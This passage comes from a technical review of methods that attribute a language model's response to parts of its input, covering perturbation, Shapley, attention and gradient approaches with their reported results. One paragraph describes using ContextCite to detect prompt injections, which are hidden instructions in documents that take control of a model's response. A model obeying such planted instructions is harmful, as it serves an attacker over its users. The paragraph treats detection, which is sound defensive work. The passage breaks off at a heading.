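- **Consistency:** if adding an input token always changes one response token more than another, its score for the first should be higher.
- **Cause identification:** if adding one input token always makes a response token more likely than adding another does, its score should be higher.

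They prove that LERG has all three. Ordinary Shapley values have the last two, and LIME has only the last, and only if its regression reaches the best solution.

The guarantees of consistency and cause identification apply only when one effect is larger than another in every possible context. In conversation, the effect of a word usually depends on which other words are present, and then these guarantees don't determine how to rank it. The scores are guaranteed to add up to the full difference only if they are computed from subsets of every size, including the empty input. In their experiments, Tuan and colleagues changed at most half of the input tokens, to avoid text too unlike real sentences, so their scores need not add up to the full difference.

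Tuan and colleagues used DailyDialog to fine-tune a GPT model and DialoGPT, a version of GPT trained on online discussions. The models reached perplexities of 12.35 and 11.83 respectively. The researchers computed each explanation from 1,000 altered inputs and measured the necessity and sufficiency of the top-scored tokens. On necessity, LERG_S beat a Shapley method without the usual weights by 12.8 per cent, and LERG_L beat LIME by 2.2 per cent. On sufficiency, the margins were 5.1 and 3.4 per cent. The unweighted Shapley method also beat LERG_L on necessity, so the choice between a Shapley-style average and a regression probably mattered more than the switch to ratios.

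These results are somewhat circular. LERG_S selects tokens by their effect on log-probability, and perplexity is a function of average log-probability, so LERG_S optimises nearly the same quantity that the test measures. This gives it an advantage over a method that works with raw probabilities. The comparison does show that LERG_S finds tokens that matter to the model's predictions, but some of its lead may come from this advantage.

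The individual explanations are often sensible. One traced "hot potato" in a reply back to a remark about reducing the price of gasoline, and another traced "thanks" to the polite phrase "would like". In a conversation about luggage, LERG connected "carry" with bags and suitcases but failed to treat "carry-on luggage" as one item. Tuan and colleagues point out that such an error could come from either the dialogue model or the explanation method, and that the scores don't show which.

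### When part of the input does better than all of it

When the model received only the best tokens from LERG_S, the perplexity of the reference response fell below the values for the complete inputs, 12.35 and 11.83. The model predicted the human reply better from part of the conversation than from all of it. Tuan and colleagues take this as a sign that LERG_S finds the most relevant tokens and leaves out those that add uncertainty.

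This may well describe the input correctly, but it makes the result less useful as an explanation of the model. LERG uses the reference response to choose the tokens. If a message makes two different replies plausible and the dataset happens to contain one of them, dropping the words that favour the other reply makes the reference response more likely and so lowers the perplexity. Those words still influenced the model, and a complete account of its behaviour on the full message would include them. If the goal is to recover what the model did, the chosen tokens should ideally give the same perplexity as the full input, 12.35, rather than a lower one.

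Tuan and colleagues found a similar pattern on Persona-Chat and on a set of news summaries. As they kept more tokens, perplexity fell to a minimum and then rose again. The minimum came earlier than on DailyDialog, which they suggest may mean that these inputs contain fewer key terms. LERG's formulas don't require a human reply, so a developer could apply them just as well to the response the model generated.

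### ContextCite: random deletions and a sparse surrogate

A thousand altered inputs is a lot to explain one short reply, and far too many for a long conversation with a large model. ContextCite (Cohen-Wang et al., 2024) usually needs 32 altered inputs.

It first creates random versions of the context by tossing a fair coin for each source (usually a sentence), so that on average half of them remain. For each version v it computes f(v), the probability that the model assigns to the original response. This takes one pass through the network and no new text. Probabilities are awkward for a linear formula because they can't go below 0 or above 1, so ContextCite converts them with the logit function, log(f / (1 − f)), which has no such limits. Finally, it fits

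logit f(v) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ

and reports the weights w₁, …, wₙ as the attribution scores.

The fit uses LASSO, a form of regression that adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. The penalty pushes small weights to exactly zero, which suits cases where only a few sources matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested whether few sources matter by deleting sentences one at a time, on news summaries and on questions about Wikipedia articles. For a typical statement, only a few deletions changed its probability by a factor of two or more.

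This sparsity also reduces the number of runs needed. An ordinary regression needs at least as many measurements as it has weights to estimate. If only k of n sources matter, the number of random deletions LASSO needs grows in proportion to k × log n, so doubling the length of the context adds little. In one example, a model answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences, and 32 deletions were enough. Two sentences accounted for most of the response, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of the effects of removing each.

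Explaining a response this way takes about 32 times as much computation as generating it, although the runs can be done in parallel. The same runs can be used to explain any statement in the response, so explaining a second sentence takes almost no extra computation. They can't be reused for another conversation because, as *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) notes, a surrogate of this kind describes a single example.

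Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, with two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. One test deletes the top-scored sources and measures the fall in log-probability. The other, the linear datamodeling score, is the rank correlation between the actual effects of new random deletions and the effects predicted by adding up the sources' scores. ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention, gradients and text similarity. It also beat the Shapley weighting of Lundberg and Lee, especially with few deletions. Both tests measure likelihood, which Trinh and colleagues point out does not directly show whether the model gets the task right.

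The practical uses are perhaps better evidence. Llama-3-8B was better at judging whether its own answers were correct when it was given only the sources that ContextCite had ranked highest, and it gave better answers when it tried again with only those sources. The better answers are a little surprising, since an answer based on the wrong sentences should stay wrong. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that the model often finds the right sentences but misreads them because of irrelevant text around them. Unlike the low perplexities in the LERG experiments, these improvements did not depend on knowing the correct answer beforehand.

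ContextCite is also good at finding prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a document or web page to take control of the response. In more than 95 per cent of successful attacks, the hidden instruction had the highest score of any source, though two of the test sets had only 20 and 22 examples. One of the misses was due to a wrong label in the test. Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about Tupper Lake, New York, that contained an attack. ContextCite correctly attributed the refusal to a sentence about a Vietnam War protester who set himself on fire, and the model still refused when the attack was removed.

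All of these tests used an article or a set of documents as the context, not a conversation. The turns of a dialogue depend on each other more than the sentences of an article do. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the sentence about Charlie changes the meaning of the last sentence, because "he" then refers to John. Deleting half the turns of a chat would leave answers without their questions and corrections without the statements they correct. The scores also predicted the effects of new deletions less well when the sources were single words, perhaps because words depend on each other so strongly.

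ContextCite holds the earlier part of a response fixed, so it may find no source for the age in "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." AttriCoT, the method in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), scores earlier parts of the output as well as the input. It could therefore attribute the age to the birth year, and a further step could link the birth year to the document.

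### Facts that appear many times

Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspect that their linear formula will fail when many sources contain the same information, since the response then changes only if all of them are missing. This happens in the dinner example. A linear fit to the log-probabilities gives each of the two turns 2.0, the same as the Shapley value, but it predicts −0.1 with both turns and −4.1 with neither, when the true values are −1.0 and −5.0. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend computing the linear datamodeling score on a few extra deletions as a check, but this would not reveal the error, because the score compares only the order of the results, which is correct here.

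With more copies, the scores themselves collapse. Suppose that a fact appears in several turns, that any one of them gives the response a log-probability of −1, and that without all of them it drops to −5. Each turn would then get these scores:

| Copies of the fact | Leave-one-out | Shapley value | Linear fit to random deletions | Chance that 32 random deletions ever remove every copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
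| 2 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 64% |
| 10 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.008 | 3% |

The linear column assumes unlimited deletions, with each source present half the time, and no LASSO penalty. A copy then receives credit only when all the others are missing. With ten copies and 32 deletions, ContextCite would usually never test an input without the fact, so it could not measure the fact's effect. The Shapley scores are small too, but they add up to 4.

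A long chat could plausibly contain ten copies of a fact. The user states it once, the model repeats it in its replies, and a summary or memory file may include it again. One remedy is to delete all the turns that mention the fact at once, but then the researcher has to know in advance which fact to look for.

Other researchers have tried to measure such interactions directly. For the two turns about the vegetarian guest, a simple interaction score is v(both) − v(first) − v(second) + v(neither), which comes to −3.6. The negative sign means that the turns can replace each other, while a positive sign would mean that the model needs both, as when a question combines two facts. The number of possible interactions grows very quickly with the number of inputs, so earlier methods could handle only about 20 inputs. *SPEX* (2025) handles about 1,000 by assuming that only a few interactions are large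 and finding them with signal-processing techniques. It reproduced the model's outputs up to 20 per cent more faithfully than methods that score each input separately.

SPEX can require tens of thousands of runs to explain one response. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, 2025) cuts this by a factor of ten by fitting decision trees and reading the important interactions from them. Interactions among many inputs tend to come with interactions among smaller groups of the same inputs, and decision trees can represent such nested patterns. ProxySPEX probably still takes too much computation for routine use in a chat product, but it would make sense for explaining one response that caused serious harm.

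*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) takes the opposite view of duplicates. Its method, RISE, credits a source only with what the rest of the context cannot supply, so that repeated text doesn't get credit. Both turns about the vegetarian guest would therefore score low, much as they do with leave-one-out. This is useful for finding unique text, but it would not show why the model avoided meat.

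### Cheaper and finer scores

Other work reduces the computation that leave-one-out requires. *AttriBoT* (2024) uses a smaller model in place of the large one and tests groups of sources before testing individual sources within the promising groups. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many model calls are enough to approximate all the leave-one-out scores at once with a mathematical guarantee, provided that the model's behaviour is stable in a certain sense. Even a perfect approximation would give each turn about the vegetarian guest a score of 0.2, because that is the true leave-one-out score.

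*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) scores individual words, such as dates and names, without deleting any of them, because testing every word in a long context by deletion takes a lot of computation. For each token in the context, it stores a vector that represents the words leading up to that token. To explain a token in the response, it computes the same kind of vector for the text before that token and finds the most similar stored vectors. The context tokens stored with those vectors then vote on the next word. An efficient algorithm can compute exact Shapley values for this kind of vote without trying every subset.

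On two datasets where people had marked the passage behind certain words, TokenShapley with Llama-3 found the right passage in 92.5 and 82.2 per cent of cases. A method that compares the model's internal vectors did so in 83.9 and 70.8 per cent. On questions about Wikipedia articles, TokenShapley's F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) was 0.417, about the same as the 0.412 for ContextCite with 256 deletions. Xiao and colleagues also removed the sentences each method ranked highest from news articles and measured the fall in Llama-3's log-probability. The fall was 1.01 for TokenShapley, compared with 1.38 for ContextCite with 64 deletions and 0.88 with 8. They note that ContextCite directly optimises this measure.

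The results are mixed because the Shapley values are exact for the voting system, which is a stand-in for the language model. In that system, a context token can receive a positive score only if it is identical to the response token. This works well for dates, names and quotations, and exact matches score well against the human labels. In the earlier example of the rainy hike, "waterproof" never appears in the conversation, so TokenShapley could not trace the advice to wear waterproof boots back to the forecast. It would also miss the links that LERG found between "thanks" and "would like". TokenShapley is therefore better at finding where a word could have come from than at showing what caused a conversational reply.

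*MaxShapley* (2025), a method for search engines that write answers, also avoids rerunning the model. It uses a language model to break the answer into key points and rate how well each source supports each point, then calculates the Shapley values from those ratings. This avoids the noise of judging a new answer for every subset of sources. However, it doesn't test whether a source caused the model to make a point, because a source can support a point that the model had already learned in training.

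### Models that return only text

LERG and ContextCite both need the probability of a given response under an altered input, but developers who use a commercial model often receive only text. They can still rerun the model with some sources removed and compare each new response with the original, but they have to choose how. *llmSHAP* (2025) gives two options, the sentiment of the response and its similarity to the original. Different choices will give different scores, and *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) argues that Shapley values have no well-founded theory for open-ended text.

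With random sampling, the same subset of sources can produce different responses, in which case some of the guarantees behind Shapley values no longer hold. The approach in *llmSHAP* can store the first response for each subset and reuse it, which makes the calculation consistent. But the stored response is still a single random draw, so repeating the analysis from scratch could produce different scores.

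*RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) keeps the closed model's response and uses a smaller open model to compute how likely that response is under each altered input. This provides probabilities, which the closed model does not expose, and avoids many calls to it. In their experiments, the attributions were more informative than those from leave-one-out. However, the scores measure how the smaller model depends on the input. If a sentence affects the smaller model but did not affect the closed one, the explanation will be wrong, and the scores will not show the error.

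In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) train a surrogate specifically to imitate the closed model. Their system, ESCI, queries that model 20,000 times and uses the results to train a network to assign low "energy" to prompts and responses that belong together and high energy to mismatched ones. Some mismatches combine part of a prompt with part of an unrelated response, so that the network has to learn which sentences go together. Others use responses written by people or other models.

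A second network then learns to select prompt sentences. It is trained to choose sentences that fit the response well and whose removal leaves a prompt that fits badly, and it is penalized for selecting too much. Once trained, it scores a new prompt in a single step without querying the closed model. A version of LIME that works with text alone needed 1,000 queries per prompt, so ESCI uses fewer queries in total after about 20 prompts.

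The savings come with some loss of accuracy. Rezaee and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B write short biographies from lists of facts, then gave it only the facts that ESCI had selected, or only the others. On a scale from 0 to 1, the new text supported the original sentence at 0.62 with the selected facts and 0.51 without them, a gap of 0.11. The gap was 0.13 for the text-only version of LIME and −0.24 for random selection. On Gemma-2-9B, the gaps were 0.23 for ESCI and 0.25 for LIME. When the researchers instead measured similarity of meaning by comparing sentence vectors, the gaps on Llama were 0.30 for LIME, 0.24 for simple word matching between the facts and the biography, and 0.02 for ESCI.

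These figures come from two open models that the researchers treated as closed. For GPT-4o-mini, the only truly closed model they set out to explain, they compared the sentences ESCI selected with those selected by other language models. This comparison shows agreement, but not whether the sentences influenced the response. They also describe the method as observational. ESCI learns which prompt sentences usually accompany which responses, and a sentence can regularly accompany a kind of response without causing it.

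In one example, a user asks why people say "half a dozen" instead of "six" and adds "Explain like I'm five." The response mentions a box of cookies. For one sentence of that response, ESCI gave the request for a simple explanation a score of 0.82 and the question itself 0.18. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to score the same prompt, it gave the request 0 and the question 0.70. Rerunning the model several times without "Explain like I'm five" would give direct evidence of how that request affected the response.

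## Attention weights and gradients as evidence

A developer with access to the network's internals can use attention weights and gradients as well as reruns with altered inputs. A transformer already computes attention weights while it generates a response. Gradients require one extra backward pass through the network and describe how the response's probability would react to tiny changes in the input. Both methods take much less computation than dozens of reruns. Neither directly measures what would happen if part of the conversation were missing, so researchers have had to test how well they predict it.

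### What an attention weight is

A transformer computes attention in units called heads. At each position, a head computes a query vector q, and it compares q with a key vector kᵢ from every position i that it can see. In a decoder, that means the current position and all earlier ones. Each position also has a value vector vᵢ, which carries the information the head passes on:

wᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ / √d)

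output = w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ

Here d is the length of the key vectors. The weights wᵢ are positive and add up to one, but they don't necessarily measure each word's share of responsibility. Each weight is only one factor in the product wᵢvᵢ, and vᵢ may contain information from other words as well. So if a head puts 70 per cent of its weight on "rain" just before the model writes "waterproof", that alone doesn't establish that the forecast led to the advice.

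### The dispute of 2019

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether words with high attention weights are responsible for a model's output. Most of their models were classifiers with one attention layer on top of an LSTM that read the text in both directions. The attention layer took a weighted average of the LSTM's vectors, one per word, and a final layer turned the average into a prediction.

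They ranked the words of each text by attention weight and compared this ranking with those by gradient and by leave-one-out. Their measure of agreement, Kendall's τ, is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. On IMDb film reviews, attention had an average τ of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with leave-one-out. On posts about hockey and baseball, both figures were around 0.1. Gradients and leave-one-out generally agreed with each other much better than attention agreed with either.

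When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a layer that processes each word separately, agreement between attention weights and gradients on IMDb rose to about 0.65. They suspect that the LSTM lowers agreement because its vector for one word also contains information about the others. If so, a large attention weight at the position of "waste" may reflect information about other words.

Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights while leaving the rest of the model alone. Shuffling the weights often made little difference to the prediction, even when the original weights were concentrated on a few words. They then searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01. For one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the new ones highlighted "was", but the prediction stayed the same. They argue that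 a heatmap of the original weights is therefore misleading. There were exceptions. When a model predicted from hospital records that a patient had diabetes, shuffling the weights usually did change the prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the comparison of rankings convincing but objected to the altered weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with the same parameters for every text, whereas Jain and Wallace picked new weights for each text separately. The average IMDb review has 179 words and the model outputs a single number, so many sets of weights can be expected to produce the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention can provide an explanation without being the only one.

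Their own tests began with a version of the classifier that gives every word the same weight. On two news datasets it did almost as well as the original (0.960 against 0.964 on one of them), so those datasets are of little use for testing attention. They also retrained the model with eight random seeds, and for some kinds of text the weights varied a lot from seed to seed, even without deliberate manipulation.

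Next, they trained an adversary, a complete model that imitates the original's predictions while using different attention weights. On IMDb, one adversary was as accurate as the original, although its attention weights diverged from the original's by 0.405, out of a maximum of 0.69. Jain and Wallace's search had found more extreme alternatives, but even under the stricter rules a model could reach the same predictions with quite different attention.

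Wiegreffe and Pinter gave fixed weights to a simpler model that processes each word in isolation. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is best.

| Dataset | Original LSTM | LSTM, equal weights | Simple model, equal weights | Simple model, LSTM's weights | Simple model, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
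| SST (film review sentences) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights helped the simple model on all four datasets. The adversary's weights did equally well on anaemia but much worse on the other three, and on the two sets of film reviews they did worse than uniform weights. Learned attention is therefore not arbitrary. But this test shows only that the weights pick out words useful for the task, not that the LSTM's own prediction depended on those words. The weak agreement between attention and leave-one-out, which both sides accept, is more direct evidence about that dependence, and it is a reason not to read a heatmap as a list of the words that caused the prediction.

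Attention can still communicate a classifier's decision well. Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, gave a few highlighted words to a simple model or a person, who had to guess the classifier's prediction. The guesses were generally more accurate when the words were chosen by attention than by gradients or erasure. The experiment tests plausibility more than faithfulness, because words that suggest the predicted label may not be the ones the classifier used.

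### Many layers, many heads and the first token

Neither side tested text generation. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that the debate was largely about encoders that classify text. Attention weights are harder to interpret in a decoder, partly because there are so many. Llama-3.2-1B, a small model by current standards, has 16 layers with 32 heads each, so it computes 512 sets of weights for every token it generates. The usual shortcut is to average them.

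Information also moves between positions. Suppose a model processes "vegetarian guest?" and, in the first layer, the position of "guest" puts 0.9 of its attention weight on "vegetarian". In the second layer, the question mark puts 0.8 of its weight on "guest" and only 0.1 on "vegetarian". Someone who looks only at the second layer would miss that the vector at "guest" now contains much of the model's information about the diet.

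Attention rollout, a method from *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), follows such paths by multiplying the weights along them. A transformer layer also adds each position's old vector to the new one, and rollout represents this by mixing the attention matrix A with the identity matrix I in equal parts:

Â = 0.5A + 0.5I

The rollout over two layers is Â₂Â₁. If the question mark's remaining weight in the second layer is on itself, and its weights in the first layer are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, rollout gives "vegetarian" 0.26, "guest" 0.25 and the question mark 0.50. "Vegetarian", which the second layer seemed to ignore, now scores slightly higher than "guest". However, the equal parts are a guess, which *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) calls unjustified. Rollout also does not account for the size of the value vectors.

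That omission matters most for the first token. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) measured how much attention weight the last token of a 4,096-token text puts on the first one, averaged over 256 texts. In all but the bottom two layers, the share was often more than half, regardless of the first token's meaning. Researchers call such tokens attention sinks. A head's weights must add up to one even when no token is relevant, and the first token is a convenient place for the excess weight because every later position can attend to it.

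According to *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), the first token's value vector is much smaller than those of other tokens. If, hypothetically, the first token had a weight of 0.6 and a value vector of length 0.1, it would contribute 0.06. Another token with a weight of 0.05 and a value vector of length 2 would contribute more, 0.1, but a heatmap of attention weights would make the first token look more important.

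Ignoring the first token does not fully solve the problem. *Unveiling and Harnessing Hidden Attention Sinks* (2024) also found sinks at later tokens, mostly in the middle layers. It is also unclear whether sinks carry information. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites work that treats them as a way for a head to do nothing, but also a recent analysis in which the sink carries information about the whole input. Deleting the first token does not settle the question, because this changes the sum that all the other weights depend on and badly damages the model's output. A deletion test would therefore rate the token as highly necessary even if its content were irrelevant.

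Attention weights can also be nearly the same when the model behaves differently. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied instructions not to use a certain word, which models sometimes break. Among the cases where most failures occurred, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average weight of 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it obeyed. "Do not" received 0.006 either way. The difference between obeying and failing must therefore have come from elsewhere in the computation.

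### Gradients

A gradient describes how sensitive the output is to the input. Let F(x) be the log-probability of the response, or of one token in it, and let xᵢ be the embedding of input token i, the vector that represents the token when it enters the network. The gradient gᵢ(x) collects the slopes of F with respect to each number in xᵢ. Three common scores use it:

gradient norm = sum of the absolute values in gᵢ(x)

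gradient × input = gᵢ(x) · xᵢ

integrated gradients = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ gᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

The gradient norm measures how strongly a token affects the response, but not in which direction. Gradient × input has a sign, so it can separate tokens that favour the response from those that count against it. Both depend only on the slope at the actual input, so they can mislead when the effect of a change levels off.

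The vegetarian guest is such a case. Let a₁ and a₂ be the strengths of the two turns that mention the guest's diet, from 0 for absent to 1 for present, and suppose that

F = −5 + 4 × [1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)]

Either turn alone raises the log-probability from −5 to −1, and adding the other has no further effect. The slope with respect to a₁ is 4(1 − a₂), which is zero when both turns are present. Gradient × input therefore gives both turns a score of zero, just as leave-one-out does.

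Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in 2017, avoids this by averaging the slope along a path from a reference input x′ to the real one. If both turns grow from 0 to 1 together, the slope falls steadily from 4 to 0 and averages 2. Each turn gets 2.0, the same as its Shapley value, and the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′). The method requires a separate gradient calculation at each of several points along the path. Most of those points are blends of embeddings that don't correspond to any real text, and the scores depend on the choice of reference.

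The result of any gradient method also depends on what counts as input. In an example from *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026), a model is translating into French and has written "Le chien est". Most of the score for the next word, "noir", goes to the French words already written if they count as input, and to "black" if only the prompt does. Both results are correct, but a user who wants to know which part of the request led to "noir" needs the second.

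### Why this word and not another

High scores often go to input words that any response would depend on. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) gave GPT-2 the text "Can you stop the dog from", which it continued with "barking". Gradient × input put the highest score on "from". That word matters because it requires a verb ending in "-ing", but "crying" and "walking" would also fit.

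Yin and Neubig therefore explain why the model chose one token, the target, over another, the foil. If q is the model's output for a token, they compute gradients of

q(target | x) − q(foil | x)

in place of q(target | x). With "crying" as the foil, "dog" becomes important. With "walking" as the foil, it is "stop". For leave-one-out, the contrastive score is the fall in the target's output when a source goes, minus the fall in the foil's.

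Dialogue needs this contrast more than most tasks, because so many responses to a message are acceptable. In the hiking example, the model could have recommended comfortable boots rather than waterproof ones. Suppose that "comfortable" had a probability of 0.15. With further invented numbers, leaving out one sentence at a time might change the log-probabilities as follows:

| Sentence removed | Fall for "waterproof" | Fall for "comfortable" | Contrastive score |
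|---|---|---|---|
| "Rain is forecast for Saturday." | 2.1 | −0.7 | 2.8 |
| "We're hiking for six hours." | 0.0 | 1.1 | −1.1 |
| "What should I wear?" | 3.7 | 3.6 | 0.1 |

Ordinary leave-one-out ranks the question first, which is accurate but unhelpful, because the model wouldn't recommend clothes at all without it. The contrastive scores remove this shared effect and also show that the sentence about the hike's length counted against "waterproof", although removing that sentence left the word's probability unchanged.

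Yin and Neubig tested the method on pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "themselves" or "herself" after "Many teenagers were helping". Grammar determines which earlier word should matter, in this case "teenagers". Contrastive scores generally identified that word more reliably than ordinary scores, which did not always beat random ones. The advantage tended to be larger when the word was further back, which is encouraging for using the method on conversations.

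They also asked ten graduate students to guess which of two words GPT-2 had given the higher probability, for a total of 4,000 guesses. Accuracy rose only from 61.4 per cent without an explanation to 64.0 per cent with gradient × input and 65.6 per cent with its contrastive version. When GPT-2 had given the wrong word the higher probability, the students' accuracy was just 52 per cent even with contrastive explanations, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance.

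The user has to supply the foil, and different foils give different explanations. A foil is also a single token, whereas two alternative replies may share no words. One could instead explain the difference between the log-probabilities of two complete replies, but this would mix differences in meaning with differences in wording. The contrast works best when there is an obvious alternative. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) uses it for debugging, with a token the model got wrong as the target and a plausible alternative as the foil.

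### Gradient methods for current decoders

Grad-ELLM, from Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, combines gradients with attention. At each step of the response, it takes the output o of an attention layer at the current position and computes the gradient of the next token's score with respect to each component c of o. Input token i then receives

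Hᵢ = max(0, Σ_c (∂score/∂o_c) × wᵢ × vᵢ_c)

This includes the value vector, so a sink with a tiny value receives little attribution. It also includes the gradient, so information that later layers don't use receives little attribution too. Huang and Chan replace the usual attention weights, which are too concentrated on a few tokens, with a version rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They then sum Hᵢ over several layers.

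Huang and Chan's main test of necessity blanks out tokens at random, giving higher-scored tokens a higher chance, and keeps the expected number of blanked tokens equal across methods. Averaged over five datasets, Grad-ELLM came first on both main models, with 0.520 against 0.517 for the runner-up on one and 0.919 against 0.887 on the other. Randomly assigned token scores reached 0.499 on the first model, so the differences there are tiny. On the second, the lead comes entirely from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Over the other four datasets, Grad-ELLM averages 0.55 and plain attention 0.57. For each dataset and model, Huang and Chan also chose the number of layers that did best on this kind of test.

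The table shows the time needed to explain one film review with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, alongside the results of a more standard deletion test on three classification datasets. Higher deletion scores are better.

| Method | Seconds per review | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, last layer | 0.31 | 0.276 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.32 | 0.269 |
| Gradient × input | 0.63 | 0.265 |
| Integrated gradients, 16 steps | 6.45 | 0.245 |
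| ReAGent (replaces words using a second model) | 17.50 | 0.237 |
| Value Zeroing (blanks each token's value in turn) | 45.20 | 0.286 |
| Random scores | – | 0.231 |

Value Zeroing, the most direct intervention, did best but took about 140 times as long as Grad-ELLM. Plain attention did nearly as well with almost no computation, a better result than the 2019 experiments would suggest. But all three datasets have one-word answers, so the results may not apply to conversational replies.

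Two other methods from 2026 address the levelling-off problem. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and Maliha, 2026) adds second derivatives, which describe how the slope changes. In the dinner example the slopes are zero, but the second derivative for the two turns together is −4, a sign that each can substitute for the other. HETA also tracks influence across layers and measures the effect of masking tokens. Pramanik and colleagues report that it beat existing methods on several models.

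*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) runs the model once on the real prompt and once with the chosen tokens masked, scoring the same response both times. It replaces the ordinary gradient, which is the slope at the real input, with the slope of the straight line between the two runs, (h₁ − h₀) / (a₁ − a₀) for an operation that turns a into h. When two factors in a product change together, it splits their joint effect equally. The scores therefore add up exactly to the measured change in log-probability, and their signs show whether each token supports or opposes the response. In the dinner example, DeltaTrace gives each turn a score of 2.0, using two forward runs and one backward pass.

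On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace had the best deletion scores on 10 of 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks. The deletion test masks tokens with the same end-of-text marker that DeltaTrace uses as its reference, which probably gives DeltaTrace some advantage. On HotpotQA, where answers require several facts, its top-ranked sentences included all the supporting facts in 85 per cent of examples, compared with 35 per cent for a perturbation method and 88 per cent for AttnLRP, an older method that passes relevance scores backwards through the layers. DeltaTrace took about 0.7 seconds to explain an example.

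DeltaTrace also works on Qwen3.5-9B, in which some layers replace ordinary attention with a running memory. These layers lack the usual attention weights, so methods that depend on those weights can't cover the whole model.

### Learning which heads to trust

Averaging attention weights across all heads treats the heads as equally informative, although some are more informative than others. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) compared four methods on cases where it was known whether the model had used the context. MechLight, which was adapted from mechanistic interpretability research, performed best, and gradient-based methods were of little use. Every method became less accurate as the context grew longer, so they may be less reliable for long chats.

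*Learning to Attribute with Attention* introduces AT2, which learns from deletions how far to trust each head. For a source s and a response Y, it adds up the weights that head h in layer l puts on the tokens of s and averages the sum over the tokens of Y. The score of the source is

score(s) = Σ_l Σ_h θ_lh × Attn_lh(s, Y)

with one coefficient θ_lh per head. To find the coefficients, the researchers took 2,000 training examples and made 32 random deletions in each, as ContextCite does. They then chose the coefficients for which the summed scores of the remaining sources best matched the response's probability, after the same logit transformation. AT2 can reuse these coefficients for any later response from the same model, which ContextCite can't do with its weights.

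In one example, Phi-3.5-mini was given a report on an American football game and generated a statement that Neil Rackers' three field goals were from 27, 21 and 25 yards, the shortest being 21. One attention head in layer 19 put large weights on exactly those three distances, while others put them on seemingly unrelated words. The average weight over all heads was highest for an apparently arbitrary token. AT2 highlighted the relevant tokens, much as a ContextCite-style formula did after 256 deletions.

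The researchers tested AT2 on news summaries and on questions with supporting documents, using Phi-3.5-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. They also used it to trace the answers of a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, to sentences in its chain of thought. AT2 consistently beat average attention and the gradient norm, both at finding the sources whose removal hurt the response most and at predicting the effects of new deletions. It performed about as well as a ContextCite-style formula fitted to many deletions, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did badly. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked nearly as well as those learned from the task itself.

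Once trained, AT2 explains a response in less than half the time of a single forward pass, while the deletion method needs at least 32 passes. Training takes about 64,000 passes, so AT2 requires less total computation than the deletion method after roughly 2,000 explained responses. On HotpotQA, the model gave better answers when it saw only the passages that AT2 ranked highest, and the improvement was larger than when the deletion method ranked the passages using 32 deletions per question.

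AT2 shows that attention is unreliable partly because of how people combine the weights. Its coefficients are still averages over many examples, so a head that is usually informative can mislead in a particular case. Its scores predict the effect of deleting each source, and a developer who needs to be sure about one response can delete the top-scored sources and check.

None of these tests used long conversations. When Tang and colleagues applied AT2 and average attention to agent conversations, the two methods found on average only 18 per cent of the turns that the information originally came from. They tended to trace it back only to a later turn in which the model had repeated it.

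## Tracing a response back through earlier turns

A model that has summarised a booking record can answer later questions from the summary alone. AT2 and average attention score the whole transcript in a single pass, so they attribute such answers to the summary and don't trace them back to the record. This may correctly identify what the model used at that moment, but it doesn't help someone check whether the summary was right. Tang and colleagues call this failure provenance collapse. Their method, Tokengeist, also traces the summary to the text it relied on, and repeats this step until it reaches text that the model did not write.

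### A refund claim

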